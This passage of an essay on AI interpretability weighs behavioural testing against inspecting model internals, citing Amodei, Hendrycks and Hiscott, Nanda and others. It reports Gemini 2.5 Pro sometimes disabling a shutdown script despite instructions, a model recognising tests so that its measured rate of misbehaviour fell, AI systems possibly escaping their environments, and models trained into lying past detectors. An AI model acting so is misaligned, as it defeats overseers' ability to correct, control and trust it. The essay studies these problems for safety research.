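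The subtraction only partly removed the recognition and may have disturbed other things, so the 8% is not the model's true rate in ordinary use. But it does show that the 0% was poor evidence of that rate. Computational reliabilists could fairly reply that the tests were bad and that their theory requires good ones, but in this case the researchers got a better test by changing something inside the model.

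Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, had made the general argument in April 2025 in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that watching a model's behaviour is an unreliable test for deceit because deceit is what is being tested for, just as asking people whether they are terrorists would be an unreliable way to find terrorists. Testers also find ways to trick a model into giving dangerous information only by chance, one at a time. And opaque models cannot be used for some purposes, such as mortgage decisions, however well they have performed, because the law requires lenders to be able to explain those decisions.

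Amodei wanted a tool that, like a medical scanner, would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, but he thought AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". That standard rules out total ignorance but doesn't require full understanding. The goal he set Anthropic for 2027 was to detect most problems in models reliably, which a scanner could do without anyone being able to explain the whole model.

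Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL raised a similar alarm in *Science* in June 2026. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports their worry that people understand AI less and less while AI gets better at modelling people, including their fears and their need to belong. According to a Vietnamese news report, Báo Gia Lai's *Cảnh báo AI đang tiến hóa vượt ngoài tầm hiểu biết*, they also say that AI systems increasingly design and improve other AI systems, and that groups of them may come to communicate in ways that drift away from human language. If they are right, track records will also become less useful, because each one covers a single model and its successor may work differently.

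Someone who does not understand a model might still understand the controls around it well enough to trust them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) questions whether people understand even the controls well enough, because AI systems may break out of the closed environments people run them in. It also says it may be useful in itself to know that people cannot understand a model. A company that knows it cannot predict a model has a reason to give it fewer powers.

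### Complete explanations or useful tools

Researchers who agree on looking inside models still disagree about how much to look for. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the search for mechanisms was a mistake from the start. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a modern model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph. If that were possible, they say, engineers could probably replace the model with something far simpler. A shortened account would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

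The point about unusual cases is stronger than the point about size, and it fits what Friedman and colleagues found when they simplified small networks. The point about size applies only if the explanation has to fit in a paragraph. Students spend years learning how the body works from thousands of pages, and we don't expect those pages to do what a body does.

In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott also review the field's record. One popular method highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly matter to a network's decision, but its output barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A team at DeepMind spent months tracing how a model with 70 billion weights handled one task, and the parts they identified did less well when the format of the question changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".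 They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. They suggest that even Amodei's comparison to a brain scanner supports this approach, since a real scanner shows blood flow and does not trace thoughts neuron by neuron.

Williams and colleagues think that no single level of description is the true one. They reply that looking for mechanisms doesn't commit researchers to describing a model in terms of its smallest parts. The right level depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception. This answers the charge that the field is reductionist, but not the complaint about results.

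Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, accept part of that complaint. They think many studies stop after finding a part that affects some behaviour, which can give people a false sense of understanding. One group of researchers located the layers of a language model that seemed to hold a fact, but could not use this to work out where best to change the fact. Neuroscientists once hoped that detailed maps of the brain's connections would lead to explanations of thought, and were disappointed. Vilas and colleagues recommend studying a system's parts while also asking what the system achieves and what steps could achieve it.

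Given events since May 2025, "roughly nonexistent" is now too harsh. The test of Sonnet 4.5 is a clear practical success. But Lindsey's team used a pattern spread across many neurons, which is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than to a full account of a circuit.

In their December 2025 post, Nanda and his colleagues conclude from such cases that researchers should choose a task whose success anyone can check and try the simplest method first. They investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even after users had asked it to allow the shutdown. They read the reasoning it wrote out and guessed that it was confused because it had also been told to finish a set of maths problems. When they told it that shutting down came before everything else, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its neurons. Hendrycks thanked Nanda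 for saying openly that the team had changed course, and said the outcome had been foreseeable.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, written that same month by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the larger goal. It argues that someone who knows why a fix to a program works may foresee the next failure, unlike someone who changed settings until the program worked. The same should hold for methods of making models safe, especially if future models are very different from today's. The essay reports that in 2022 a circuit for one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. In OpenAI's specially trained sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain behaviour of similar complexity, and a person can often understand the circuit in a day. But the essay acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the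 strictest tests of an explanation.

A reader objected in the comments that full understanding is impossible even one question at a time, because being certain of an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, and that requires knowing the whole network. Nanda has a similar worry about neurons that are harmless alone but dangerous together. The objection is a convincing argument against certainty, but a more complete explanation could still be safer than a less complete one.

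Another reader pointed out that if developers train a model until a partial tool, such as a lie detector, stops going off, they may get a model that lies in ways the detector misses. They can reduce this risk by keeping the detector out of training and using it only as a check. Even then, if they keep discarding models that fail the check, they will slowly select for ones that can pass it.

Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. By July 2025, when he spoke to Rob Wiblin, he was hoping to detect 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, with other methods to fill the gaps. How much this would improve safety depends on which concepts are missed. If a tool can detect a concept but misses it one time in ten at random, the chance that it misses three uses in a row is about one in a thousand. If the concept is one the tool cannot detect at all, it will miss every use,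 however many times it checks.
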